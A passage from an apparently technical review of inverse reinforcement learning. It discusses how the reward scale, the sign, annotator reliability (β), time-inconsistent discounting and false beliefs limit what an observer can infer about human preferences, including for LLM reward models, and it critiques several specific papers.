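If the observer then adds a separate prior on β, the prior on the product changes again, so it is safer to set the priors on reward and β together. A sensible start is to predict the person's behaviour, for example how often they would choose the better of two options that differ by a typical amount. A prediction of 73% corresponds to a product of 1, and any pair of priors centred on that product will express this prediction.

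### Normalizing the reward

The usual remedy is to fix the size of the reward by convention. Virk and colleagues do this for two-player zero-sum games. Their method first estimates the ratio of the reward parameters to the temperature (1/β). It then separates the two by assuming that the vector of reward parameters has a known length, usually 1.

They prove that this determines the reward and the temperature uniquely under two conditions. First, the players must not choose uniformly at random, since random play would fit any reward with β = 0. Second, changing the reward parameters in any direction must change the players' behaviour. When both conditions hold, the errors in both estimates shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations.

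If the assumed length is wrong, the estimated temperature is wrong by the same factor, but the relative values are unaffected. Virk and colleagues checked this with simulated games in which the true length was 5, varying the assumed length from a tenth of the true value to ten times it. The error in the reward's direction stayed low throughout.

Fixing the total of the rewards does not fix their scale, because adding a constant to every reward leaves behaviour unchanged. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf replaced their earlier prior, which let each reward vary separately between 0 and 1, with one in which the rewards are non-negative and add up to 1. They state that this clearly separates the reward from β. The new prior does rule out doubling every reward, but it still allows the differences between rewards to shrink. Suppose A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, with β = 1. Rewards of 0.75 and 0.25, which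 also add up to 1, predict the same choices with β = 2, because the difference has halved and β has doubled. To fix the scale, the observer also has to fix the constant, for example by setting one option's reward to 0, and then fix the size of the differences.

Normalization also changes what β means. If everyone's rewards have the same size by convention, someone who cares little about the options will get a low β, and so will someone who cares a great deal but chooses carelessly. β then measures how decisive a person is and becomes a weaker measure of how rational they are.

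### When the scale matters

The scale does not matter when ranking one person's options under a single inferred reward, as Skalse and Abate's result on a wrong β showed. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that this holds even if the true β depends on the person's reward function, for example if people with stronger preferences are also more careful.

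When the observer averages over several candidate rewards, their relative scale can change which option it should pick. In the example, A has an expected advantage over B of 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48 (0.49 before rounding). If we replace R2 with a version in which B is worth 4 instead of 1, and divide the three values of β by four whenever that reward applies, the likelihoods stay the same. With the same prior weights, so do the posterior probabilities. But the expected advantage of A is now 0.74 − 4 × 0.26, which is about −0.3, so the observer should pick B. The observer could not learn which version to use from any amount of the demonstrator's behaviour. All the candidates therefore need a common scale before anyone averages them, even when only one person's preferences are involved.

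The scale also matters when the observer weighs the reward against something outside the data. If a driver takes the scenic route 73% of the time, the product of rationality and reward difference is 1. The observer still can't tell whether the view is worth a two-dollar toll to the driver, because someone who values it highly but chooses carelessly could take that route as often as someone who values it slightly and chooses carefully. If the observed choices had included tolls, the observer could have expressed the reward in dollars.

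Combining the preferences of several people raises the same difficulty. Suppose one person picks A over B 95% of the time and another picks B over A 73% of the time. With β = 1 for both, the differences in reward are 2.9 and 1, so A has the higher total reward. But if the first person is much more careful (a higher β), the second person's difference in reward may be the larger one.

A risk limit stated in units of reward also depends on the scale of the inferred rewards. A rule such as "act only if the expected loss is below 0.5" becomes twice as strict if the observer doubles every inferred reward, even though the person has not changed.

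The learner itself may also act with some randomness. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies learners that maximize reward plus a bonus for randomness, so the size of the reward determines how random they are. For moderate errors in the assumed rationality level, the resulting loss grows at most with the square of the relative error. If the demonstrator is 10% more rational than assumed, the bound is a hundredth of what it is when they are twice as rational as assumed. Collecting more demonstrations does not remove the loss.

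### Scale and the choice of questions

*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses the situations in which to request demonstrations by expected information gain, assuming a Boltzmann demonstrator with rationality level β. The gain depends on β and the reward only through their product, so an error in the product changes it, but scaling β up and the reward down by the same factor does not.

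In the example with two rewards, learning for certain which is true would provide 1 bit of information. A single choice provides 0.94 bits on average if β is 5, 0.16 bits if it is 1, and 0.007 bits if it is 0.2. If the observer knows only that these three values are equally likely, the first choice provides 0.20 bits about the reward, compared with an average of 0.37 when β is known. The observer learns less when β is unknown because the same choice could reflect a different β.

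Noise and uncertainty about the reward are also hard to tell apart in a prediction. The method that Bajgar and colleagues tested in grid worlds uses an approximation in which uncertainty about a difference in Q-values lowers the effective rationality level to

β / √(1 + 3β²v/π²)

where v is the variance of that difference. With β = 2 and v = 1, the predicted choices are those of a demonstrator with a β of about 1.3. A robot may therefore expect a nearly even split between two answers for either of two reasons. If it does not know what the person wants, the question is worth asking. If it thinks the person will answer carelessly, it is not. And even when a question is informative, deciding whether it is worth a minute of someone's time requires knowing how much is at stake, which brings back the scale.

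### Errors that do not depend on the stakes

A lapse model assumes that the demonstrator errs at random with a fixed probability, whatever the options are worth. In the simplest version, the demonstrator otherwise always takes the best action. Doubling every reward does not change which action is best, so the scale problem disappears. But the observer learns only how the options rank, not how much their rewards differ.

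A smoother model cannot ignore the reward's scale in this way. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that if behaviour changes continuously with the reward but does not depend on its scale, then behaviour must be the same for every reward function. Shrinking any reward towards zero leaves the behaviour unchanged, so by continuity that behaviour must match the behaviour at zero reward. The simple lapse model avoids this only because its predictions jump when the ranking of two options reverses.

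Choices between a single pair of options cannot distinguish a Boltzmann demonstrator from one who sometimes picks at random and otherwise always picks the better option. If the options differ by 1 unit of reward, a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and so does the other demonstrator if they pick at random 54% of the time. If the difference grows to 5 units, the Boltzmann demonstrator's error rate falls to 0.7%, while the other's stays at 27%. To tell them apart, an observer needs choices with both small and large stakes, and some independent reason to believe that the stakes differ.

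Many systems could model both kinds of error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a model by Christiano and colleagues in which people follow the Boltzmann model 90% of the time and answer at random otherwise. With two options, every answer has a probability of at least 5% under every reward, so no single answer can change the odds between two rewards by more than a factor of 19. Suppose the options in the example differed by 5 units and β were 1. After three As and one B, the pure Boltzmann model would give R2 a probability of 0.005%, and adding the 10% lapse rate would raise that to 0.35%. The observer would still be confident, but a single mistaken answer could mislead it much less. The lapse rate is a probability, so unlike β, it does not depend on the scale of the reward.

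Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf considered the Boltzmann formula "rather awkward and hard to justify" and proposed a different way to describe imperfection. The observer states a prior on ε, an upper bound on the value the demonstrator's behaviour gives up in any state. The method then draws plausible policies given the data and calculates how much each would lose under each candidate reward. For a given policy and ε, it assigns probability only to rewards under which the loss stays below ε, then averages the results over the prior. This approach needs no formula for individual mistakes, but it also needs a fixed reward scale, because ε is measured in units of reward and any behaviour is within ε of optimal if the rewards are small enough.

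### A separate β for each situation

People are more reliable in some situations than in others, which a single β cannot represent. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant with a function β(s) of the state. This makes the reward harder to identify, because the scale problem arises separately in every state.

Suppose a driver takes the faster of two routes on 95% of weekdays and 60% of weekend days, and the time saved is always the same. If β is constant, the observer must conclude that saving time is worth about seven times as much to the driver on weekdays. If β can differ between weekdays and weekends, saving time may be worth the same throughout, and the driver may just choose less carefully at weekends. Both explanations fit these percentages exactly. As long as β is always positive, the observer still learns that the driver prefers the faster route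 on both kinds of day, but cannot compare the strength of the two preferences without a prior on how much β varies.

Assuming a constant β is also unsafe when the true β varies between states. A wrong β is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of policies only when β is the same in every state. In the driver's case, the constant model may overstate the value of weekday time sevenfold.

Lerner's version has a further ambiguity. It assigns each state a cost, and makes a route less probable the larger the sum of β(s) × cost(s) along it. Both β(s) and cost(s) are weighted sums of the same features of the state, so swapping the two sets of weights leaves the product, and therefore every prediction, unchanged. After the swap, the observer would attribute to preference what they had attributed to carelessness. Lerner acknowledges that we cannot tell from one person's behavior which set of weights is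 the reward and which is the rationality.

In a small grid world, Lerner's method recovered the weights of a simulated demonstrator, which were 0 and 1 for the reward and 1 and 100 for β(s). Swapping the two pairs of weights would have fitted equally well, so the prior or the list of candidates must have excluded the swapped version. Lerner also planned, but did not run, an experiment using recordings of 88 people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. It would have tested whether the inferred reward led to better play than one inferred with a constant β.

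β can also vary between the things a person cares about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* gives each feature of a task its own rationality level, to represent how much attention the demonstrator paid to it. Someone who ignores a feature and someone who does not care about it can then behave identically. The proposed solution is to request new demonstrations in which the person deliberately attends to the neglected features, and to assign those features a high β in the new data while assuming that the reward has stayed the same. This works to the extent that people can direct their attention as asked, because the researchers set the high value themselves and do not infer it.

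Lerner's solution is to observe several people who share one reward but each have their own β(s), so that what their behaviour has in common can count as evidence about the reward.

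## Many demonstrators of unequal reliability

Lerner's idea of observing several people who share one reward suits crowdsourcing, in which companies pay large numbers of workers to compare photographs, texts or chatbot answers. In the simplest model, each item has a reward r that is the same for everyone, and each worker s has their own rationality level β_s. The probability that worker s prefers item w to item l is

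P(w beats l for worker s) = σ( β_s · (r_w − r_l) )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function. If every β_s equals 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of paired comparisons. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, call the version with unequal reliabilities the heterogeneous Bradley–Terry–Luce model.

When demonstrators share a reward, the observer can compare their reliability. Suppose two workers repeatedly judge which of two photographs shows the older person. One picks photograph A 95% of the time and the other 73%, or log-odds of 2.9 and 1. The difference in reward is the same for both, so the first worker's β must be about three times the second's. The common scale of the two βs remains unknown, as it did with one demonstrator.

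The ratios determine how much each judgement counts. Suppose the observer is deciding whether A is worth one unit more than B or one unit less. A choice of A by a worker with β = 1 multiplies the odds that A is better by 2.7. The same choice by a worker with β = 0.2 multiplies them by only 1.2, so it takes five such choices to match one from the first worker. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) notes that unreliable annotators contribute nearly random comparisons, and the model gives them little weight. A worker with β = −1, who tends to pick the worse item out of malice or misunderstanding, is as informative as one with β = 1, because their choice of A is equally strong evidence for B.

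### The sign problem

Allowing negative values creates a new ambiguity. If we reverse every reward and every β_s at once, the minus signs cancel:

(−β_s) · [ (−r_w) − (−r_l) ] = β_s · (r_w − r_l)

Flipping the sign of every reward and of every worker's rationality β leaves all predictions the same but reverses the ranking. Suppose two workers usually pick A over B and a third usually picks B. Either A is better and the third worker is adversarial, or B is better and the first two are adversarial. More comparisons from the same three people cannot show which is true. Known rewards for two unequal items would fix both the sign and the scale, but many projects don't have them. Ruling out negative β, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis did with their Gamma prior, also fixes the sign. The observer then treats the third worker as a random guesser at worst and loses the information in their reversed answers.

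Other methods rely on where the search for the best fit begins. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced Crowd-BT, in which a worker reports the Bradley–Terry preference with probability η and its opposite otherwise:

P(w beats l) = η · σ(r_w − r_l) + (1 − η) · σ(r_l − r_w)

A random guesser has η = 0.5. Unlike a low β, an η below 1 leaves a fixed error rate however far apart the items' rewards are, much like the lapse model. The sign problem remains, since replacing every η with 1 − η and reversing the rewards leaves the likelihood unchanged. Chen and colleagues start the search at η = 1 for everyone, reasoning that most annotators are good.

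The simulations used 4,000 comparisons of 100 items by 100 workers and measured accuracy as the share of item pairs placed in the right order. When workers were right 67% of the time on average, Crowd-BT reached 0.869, against 0.800 for plain Bradley–Terry. When workers were right 33% of the time, Crowd-BT's accuracy fell to 0.109, meaning that it roughly reversed the true order. Estimating each worker's initial η from five pairs with known answers raised accuracy in this second case to 0.897.

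Jin and colleagues start every reliability at 1 and acknowledge that this implicitly assumes a trustworthy majority. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, start every β_s at 0.8 and every reward at zero. Their Gaussian prior on β_s is centred on zero, so it treats β_s and −β_s alike and can't favour a ranking over its reverse. Under their priors, an exact posterior would give each item a 50% probability of being better than any other, whatever the data. All the confidence about which end of the ranking is the top therefore comes from the starting values.

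Two of Shejole and colleagues' results are therefore puzzling. They report identical performance whether they start from β or −β. A negative start fits equally well but reverses the ranking, so accuracy could match only if something corrected the sign afterwards. They also report high accuracy in simulations that draw β_s uniformly between −1 and 1. Over many draws, a method that initially treats every worker as reliable would average 50%, because adversarial workers would outweigh competent ones half the time. The high scores require either favourable draws or a separate sign correction.

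A prior that favours competence would make the assumption explicit. Suppose each worker independently has a 90% chance of being competent and otherwise reverses the right answer. If two workers clearly prefer A and one clearly prefers B, the odds that A is better are (0.9² × 0.1) to (0.1² × 0.9), or 9 to 1. Each further worker on the majority side multiplies the odds by nine. That confidence is justified only if workers err independently, which they don't when they share a misconception.

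### Fitting rewards and reliabilities together

Shejole and colleagues' method alternates between two kinds of estimate. The difficulty is the logistic function, which rules out a simple formula for the best-fitting rewards. With η now standing for β_s·(r_w − r_l), they use an identity known as Pólya-Gamma augmentation:

σ(η) = ½ · exp(η/2) · ∫ exp(−ω·η²/2) · p(ω) dω

The identity introduces a hidden positive number ω for each comparison, with a known distribution p. If ω were known, the log-probability of the comparison would be η/2 − ω·η²/2 plus a constant. This is quadratic in η, so it is easy to maximize.

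The E-step (expectation) replaces each ω with its expected value under the current estimates:

κ = tanh(η/2) / (2η), or 1/4 when η = 0

The M-step (maximization) then treats these values as fixed. With d for the difference in reward between the winner and the loser of a comparison, the best reliability for worker s is

β_s = Σ d / ( 2 · Σ κ·d² )

where the sums run over that worker's comparisons. With the reliabilities fixed, the best rewards solve a set of linear equations. The method alternates between the two calculations, then returns to the E-step.

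Suppose the rewards are known, and a worker picks the better of two items one unit apart in three of four comparisons. Starting from β_s = 0.8, successive rounds without a prior give 1.05, 1.09 and 1.10, approaching log 3, the value at which the model predicts the better choice 75% of the time. The default prior adds 1 to Σκ·d² and would lower the estimate to about 0.5. If the worker had picked the better item in 45 of 60 comparisons, the prior would lower the estimate only to 1.0.

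The printed algorithm updates reliabilities before rewards, which cannot work from the stated starting point. With all rewards at zero, every β_s would become zero, and the rewards would then stay at zero. The code presumably updates the rewards first.

After each round, the method subtracts the average reward from every reward and rescales the rewards so that their root-mean-square is 1. It multiplies every β_s by the factor it divided the rewards by, so the predictions don't change. This fixes the zero point and the scale of the rewards by convention, but not their sign.

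### What the convergence theorem covers

We can arrange the products β_s·r_j in a table with a row for each worker and a column for each item. If three items have rewards 1, 0 and −1, a worker with β_s = 0.5 has the row (0.5, 0, −0.5). Every row is a multiple of the same list of rewards, so the table is a rank-one matrix. Each comparison gives noisy information about the difference between two entries in a row, and the M-step fits a rank-one matrix to these differences.

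Alternating between rewards and reliabilities could get stuck at a solution that no small change improves. Shejole and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, any such solution lies within a stated distance of the M-step's best one. The distance is zero if a rank-one matrix can match the target differences exactly. Noisy choices normally prevent an exact match, because it requires every observed winner to lead its loser by nearly the same margin. Over repeated rounds, the likelihood never falls and the estimates approach a stationary point, which need not be the best overall fit. The theorem does not guarantee that the estimated rewards are close to the true ones or have the right sign.

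Its conditions are also far from those of the experiments. Rewards must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so even a worker with β_s = 1 would choose the best item over the worst only 55% of the time. No worker's comparisons may form a loop, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A. The number of comparisons must be at least on the order of the number of workers times the number of items. For the photographs described below, that product is 37.4 million, but there were only 250,249 comparisons.

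The last two conditions conflict. Without loops, each worker must compare fewer distinct pairs than there are items, so the total number of comparisons stays below the number of workers times the number of items unless workers repeat pairs. The constants in the proof require millions of times that product.

### How much accuracy improves

Shejole and colleagues tested the methods on two data sets with known answers. In FaceAge, which has 9,150 photographs, 4,091 workers judged which of two photographs showed the older person. In Chen and colleagues' reading-difficulty data, 624 workers made 11,763 comparisons of 472 passages. The table shows the share of item pairs that each method put in the right order.

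| Method | FaceAge | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, everyone equally reliable | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Jin and colleagues' heterogeneous model | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| Chen and colleagues' Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Shejole and colleagues' method | 79.21% | 69.59% |

On FaceAge, modelling reliability adds only 0.2 percentage points. This is not surprising, because FaceAge's creators had already removed workers who failed on pairs with large age gaps. Jin and colleagues' model differs from Shejole and colleagues' only in the fitting method, so the two should perform about equally. The newer method's clearest advantage here is speed, since it takes 6.6 seconds and the older one takes 83.

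The benefit is much larger when many workers are bad. Shejole and colleagues added simulated workers who chose at random, always favoured one side of the screen, or deliberately gave wrong answers. As these grew to 44% of the workforce, plain Bradley–Terry got substantially worse, while both versions of the heterogeneous model continued to perform well. But even at 44%, the original workers were the majority, so the experiment did not test the assumption that fixes the sign.

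With no adversaries and little data, estimating reliability can reduce accuracy. In simulations with 500 workers, 100 items and as few as 2,000 comparisons, the simpler models were more accurate. Each worker had made about four comparisons, too few to estimate their reliability well. In their simulations, Jin and colleagues measured agreement with the true ranking on a scale from −1 to 1. In their sparsest data, modelling reliability raised agreement from 0.71 to 0.88 when three users were very accurate and six were nearly random, but lowered it from 0.820 to 0.807 when all nine were equally reliable.

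### From single estimates to intervals

These rankings come from point estimates, a single best value for each reward and reliability. In the example with three good choices out of four, the best-fitting β_s is 1.1, but guessing would make the same choices only 1.7 times less probable. Treating 1.1 as exact ignores that possibility, and Ghosal and colleagues ignored the same kind of uncertainty by using a single fitted β.

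Chen and colleagues keep an approximate distribution for each reward and each worker's quality, and use it to decide whom to ask about which pair. Barnett and colleagues assume reliabilities are known when choosing whom to ask, whereas Chen and colleagues' system has to use some questions to learn about the workers. When it gave no weight to learning about them, accuracy rose quickly and then fell, because it assigned many pairs to bad workers. But the approximation treats rewards and worker qualities as independent, so it cannot represent the possibility that all the rewards and qualities are reversed together.

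Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derive confidence intervals for the reward. They assume that reliability depends on a person's context x, such as age, education or experience with chatbots:

β(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ·ψ(x)

Here ψ₀ and ψ are known functions of the context, and γ is a list of unknown weights. The reward is a weighted sum of known features φ of the question and answer, with unknown weights θ. The 95% interval for an answer's reward is

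estimated reward ± 1.96 · √( φᵀS²φ / n )

where n is the number of comparisons and S² is the inverse of

I_θθ − I_θγ · I_γγ⁻¹ · I_γθ

The first term measures how much information the data would provide about θ if γ were known. Subtracting the second term plays the role of marginalizing over reliability, because it removes the part that a change in reliability could explain equally well. If the information about θ and about γ were each 4 and the overlap were 2, this would leave 4 − 2×2/4 = 3, and the interval for θ would be 15% wider than if γ were known.

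The theory requires enough variety among people and answers, limited overlap between the effects of θ and γ, and a search that starts near the true values. It also assumes the comparisons are independent. Liu and colleagues checked the intervals on data simulated from their own model, with three reward weights and two reliability weights. At the four points they tested, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true reward 92% to 94% of the time with 200 comparisons, about 92% with 400 and about 95% with 600. The intervals were therefore slightly too narrow in smaller samples, even when all the modelling assumptions held.

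The known term ψ₀ fixes both the scale and the sign. In the simulations, half the annotators tended to prefer the worse answer, but the method could still find the right direction because ψ₀ was correct. The likelihood formula includes ψ₀, but the printed update rule omits it, which would leave both the scale and the sign ambiguous. For real data, Liu and colleagues set ψ₀ to the first of their annotator features, which assumes that its effect on reliability is exactly 1. If people with that feature were less reliable, the best fit would reverse the reward.

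They applied the method to PRISM, a data set in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers. The model had 2,048 reward weights, and they had no true reward to check coverage against. The interval for the effect of being aged 45 to 54, relative to a baseline group, ran from 0.247 to 0.257, which is implausibly narrow for 1,500 people. The calculation treats the 42,306 comparisons as independent, although each person contributed about 28 on average and people of the same age may differ.

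Another problem is that Liu and colleagues compute the interval for the difference between two answers' rewards by adding the two variances as if the errors were independent. Both rewards depend on the same estimated θ, so for two similar answers most of the error cancels and the interval is too wide.

The uncertainty estimates were still somewhat useful. To choose the best of several answers, Liu and colleagues ranked them by the lower end of the interval instead of the estimate itself. A separate reward model then scored the chosen answers. Ranking by the lower end won 17 of 20 comparisons, and its advantage in the simplest version was 0.7% to 2.2%.

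### Partial pooling

Another way to handle people with little data is to borrow information from everyone else. Shejole and colleagues' prior pulls a rarely observed worker's β_s towards zero, which amounts to treating them as a guesser. Partial pooling pulls estimates towards the population average instead. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies it to ratings from 0 to 100. Each person has a slope, which converts a reward model's score into their own rating, and an offset, which says how high they rate in general. The estimate of either is

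ω · (own estimate) + (1 − ω) · (population average), with ω = τ²/(τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance between people and V is the sampling variance of the person's own estimate. If both are 4, the estimate lies halfway between the two. With four times as many ratings, V falls to 1 and the person's own data get 80% of the weight.

On PRISM, this reduced the typical error in predicting ratings from 25.5 points to 23.3 (8.58%). Fitting each person separately reduced it to 23.7. The method did better than the population average once a person had provided five ratings, whereas separate fits needed 20 to match it. Most of the improvement came from the offsets. Adjusting only the slopes, which are closer in meaning to β_s, reduced the error by 0.74%. The share of pairs ranked correctly stayed at 68.34%, since a positive slope and an offset cannot change which answer a person is predicted to prefer.

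Raj found that 28.1% of people got worse predictions. The method pulls people with few ratings most strongly towards the average, which can misrepresent members of small groups with unusual views. It leaves the reward model unchanged and provides no distribution over rewards, so it does not replace joint inference.

Raj's results also cast some doubt on predicting reliability from demographics. Of six characteristics tested on PRISM, only gender had a statistically significant effect on offsets, explaining 1.8% of their variation, and none had a significant effect on slopes. Slopes measure how people use a rating scale, not how consistently they choose, so this does not directly contradict Liu and colleagues' findings.

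### When people disagree about values

Assuming a shared reward can make people who want different things look unreliable. Suppose eight people judge chatbot answers by brevity and two by politeness, and brief answers are on average as polite as long ones. The two will agree with the other eight on about half the pairs. Their reward differences in the formula for β_s then add up to roughly zero, so the method treats them as random guessers and almost ignores them, however carefully they chose.

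The result is worse if brief answers tend to be less polite, because the two then disagree with the majority more often than they agree, and their β_s becomes negative. The method then counts their choices in reverse, as further support for brevity.

Averaging over β_s does not correct this. Every model in the average assumes that everyone has the same reward, so as the two people make more choices, the posterior becomes more certain that they are unreliable. The family of models is misspecified, and its uncertainty about the shared reward does not indicate whether a shared reward exists.

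Tests on questions with correct answers cannot detect this failure, because dissent on such questions really is error. A person's age and a country's population, for example, do not depend on anyone's values. For this reason, Jin and colleagues chose country populations for one of their data sets instead of film rankings, which depend on personal taste.

For chatbot answers, Liu and colleagues interpret their weights as differences in rationality. The weights are higher for people aged 55 to 64, people in the United States and people somewhat familiar with language models, but this could also happen if these groups' values were closer to the inferred shared reward. Raj attributes most of the variation in slopes on PRISM to differences in people's values rather than noise in their ratings.

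Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, object to treating disagreement as noise to be removed by majority vote. They group annotations by the reasons people gave, by an expert list of values, or by social and cultural background. Each group has its own representation in the reward model and its own temperature (1/β), so the model can represent a group that values politeness as having a different reward rather than as being less reliable. But the scale problem remains within each group, so the temperature does not measure noise alone.

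Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf give each demonstrator their own reward as well as their own β. Both come from population distributions, which the method also infers, so estimates for people with little data can draw on data from the others. When each person has made many choices, the method attributes consistent disagreement to a different reward. With only a few choices, the prior on how much people's rewards vary largely determines whether the method infers that someone who disagrees has unusual preferences or is careless. Giving each person a separate reward also makes reliability harder to compare, since each reward has its own unknown scale.

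## Inferring which bias the demonstrator has

Giving each person their own β still treats their mistakes as random, so it cannot represent a bias that consistently pushes choices in one direction. The observer usually doesn't know in advance which bias to include in the demonstrator model or how strong to make it. Evans and colleagues, who described the smoker wishing to quit, infer the bias together with the reward.

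Their demonstrator walks across a small grid to get lunch. The observer sees the route and has to infer five things:

- the reward for eating at each restaurant, which can include a delayed part, so that food can be tempting now and regretted a moment later
- the walker's beliefs about which restaurants are open
- the walker's type, which is non-discounting, naive or sophisticated
- the discount rate k
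- the rationality level β, which the paper writes as α

### Two walks to lunch

Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With one-day steps and k = 1, a demonstrator prefers $100 today (valued at 100) to $110 tomorrow (valued at 55). If both rewards are delayed by 30 days, the preference reverses, because the $100 is valued at 3.2 and the $110 at 3.4.

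Naive and sophisticated walkers discount in the same way but predict their own later choices differently. A naive walker plans as though their later self will weigh the options as they do today, while a sophisticated walker knows that their later self will measure every delay from that later moment, and plans for this.

Evans and colleagues illustrate the two types with Alice and Beth. Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café but ends up eating at a donut shop, D2. This is inefficient even for someone who prefers donuts, because an identical shop, D1, is closer to her starting point. Beth starts from the same place and reaches the café by a longer route that avoids D2.

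Suppose donuts are worth 9 to both women, the café is worth 20, and k = 2. The table shows discounted values at the start and at the point where Alice turns off.

| Destination | Steps from start | Value at the start | Value one step from D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 4 | 1.00 | |
| D2 | 5 | 0.82 | 3.00 |
| Café, short route | 7 | 1.33 | 2.86 |
| Café, long route | 9 | 1.05 | |

Alice is naive. She sets off for the café because it has the highest value at the start, and gives in when the donuts are one step away. Beth is sophisticated and predicts that she would stop at D2 on the short route, so she chooses the long route (1.05) over D1 (1.00). If the long route were closed, she would walk straight to D1, although the café is worth more than twice as much to her.

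### The ridge in the joint posterior

Evans and colleagues apply Bayes' rule to all five unknowns at once, giving each an independent uniform prior within fixed limits. They replace the continuous quantities with a grid of values and calculate the probability of every combination, so the only approximation in the inference comes from the grid.

The two main remaining explanations for Alice's route are that she chooses very noisily or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donuts, or she would not have set out for it, but not so much more that she could have resisted the donuts. With the numbers above and almost no noise, her route requires a café reward between 15 and 21. Beth's route requires one between 19 and 21, because below 19 she would have gone to D1, and above 21 she could have taken the short route without giving in.

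These limits depend on k. At k = 5, Beth's detour requires a café reward between 19.7 and 24, so a reward of 23 fits her walk if k is 5 but not if k is 2. The joint posterior has a ridge along which the café reward and the discount rate k rise together. An observer who fixed k at 2 would report a narrow range for the café's reward. Marginalizing over k gives the wider range that the walk supports.

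Inferences about a demonstrator's rewards similarly depend on her beliefs. Evans and colleagues also consider Beth's route when a noodle shop along it is closed. She may have wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café. If she was confident that the noodle shop was open, the route is most probable when she values noodles highly, but if she knew it was closed, we can't infer from the route how much she likes them.

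Averaging over the grid also gives less weight to explanations that work only for a narrow range of values. If the café's reward could be anything from 0 to 40, only 15% of that range produces Alice's route at k = 2, and only 5% produces Beth's. A false belief can explain the same route under a wider range of rewards, so it gets more weight. When 71 people wrote their own explanations for one of the two routes, they too mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. But 120 people who knew that the walker was well informed, and who had seen earlier trips suggesting a preference for the café, rated explanations based on temptation highest.

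### Three lunches and fifty judges

In another test, the same walker eats at the donut shop twice and takes a detour like Beth's to eat at the café once. A model without time inconsistency infers that the walker prefers donuts and must treat the detour as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café, because a sophisticated café-lover would take a detour where one exists and might settle for donuts where none does. This probability rises if the prior makes high noise less probable.

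Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the walker preferred the café. The paper reports a 95% interval of plus or minus 7 percentage points, but 7 points is one standard error for a sample of 50. The 95% interval runs from about 40% to 68%, which is consistent with an even split. A 54% share of yes-or-no answers is also a different quantity from a probability of 0.59.

Even perfect agreement would show only that the model's inferences about what others want roughly match people's. It would not prove that the walker preferred the café, because people can share a mistaken theory of temptation. Evans and colleagues call for alternatives to human judgement as a standard. The example does show that adding one bias to the family can make an apparent preference for donuts uncertain.

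### What unlimited behaviour reveals about a discounter

Would observing more lunches settle this? Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study an observer in a very favourable position. The observer sees the demonstrator's complete policy (the exact probability of every action) and knows the demonstrator's type, the discount function, β and how actions change the world. There are finitely many states and actions, and every episode ends within a fixed number of steps.

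For naive and sophisticated Boltzmann demonstrators, behaviour provably determines the Q-values, calculated with the demonstrator's own discounting, up to a constant in each state. The same kind of ambiguity arises with exponential discounting, but it is a bigger problem here because the observer usually wants to know what would be best for the person under a more consistent way of valuing the future.

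Suppose the observer wants the best policy under exponential discounting with factor γ. Unless the demonstrator's discount for a one-step delay equals γ, for every reward function there is another that produces the same demonstrator behaviour but has different optimal policies under γ. This holds in any environment where the choice of action affects the chance of reaching at least one non-final state, which covers almost every case of interest.

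Their gym example shows how such twins arise. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits afterwards 30, and going home 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so a naive person tends to buy. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they tend to go home.

Suppose someone else enjoys buying a membership (1), mildly dislikes exercise (−1) and gets nothing from it afterwards (0). Buying is again worth 1 and exercising −1, so every choice has the same probability as before. But without discounting, exercise would leave the person in the original example better off by 14 and this person worse off by 1. An observer could not tell which of them to encourage to exercise, however many of their choices it saw.

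The theorem allows any action to have any reward, but restricting the possible rewards can remove the ambiguity. If the observer knows that buying has a reward of −1, a naive person's behaviour in this example fits only rewards of −16 for exercise and 30 for its benefits. The same knowledge does not help with a sophisticated person, who expects to skip the exercise whether those two rewards are −16 and 30 or −1 and 0. Evans and colleagues restrict the possible rewards by attaching the unknown ones to restaurants and keeping them the same from one trip to the next, and their results depend on that restriction as well as on the walks.

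### False beliefs about how the world works

A pilot who keeps crashing may not mind crashing, or may misjudge gravity. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine model the second possibility. The unknown is the demonstrator's internal dynamics, T(s′|s,a), which is the probability they would give to each next state after an action. They choose according to soft Q-values calculated from those beliefs instead of the real dynamics:

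Q(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s′) + γ·V(s′) ], with s′ drawn from the believed T

The researchers estimate T from tasks with known rewards by maximizing the probability of the observed actions, with a penalty for departing from this equation. One task is not enough, because a belief that every action leads straight to the goal could explain whatever the person does. When tasks have different goals, the same beliefs have to explain different behaviour, and in simulations the estimates became more accurate with more tasks.

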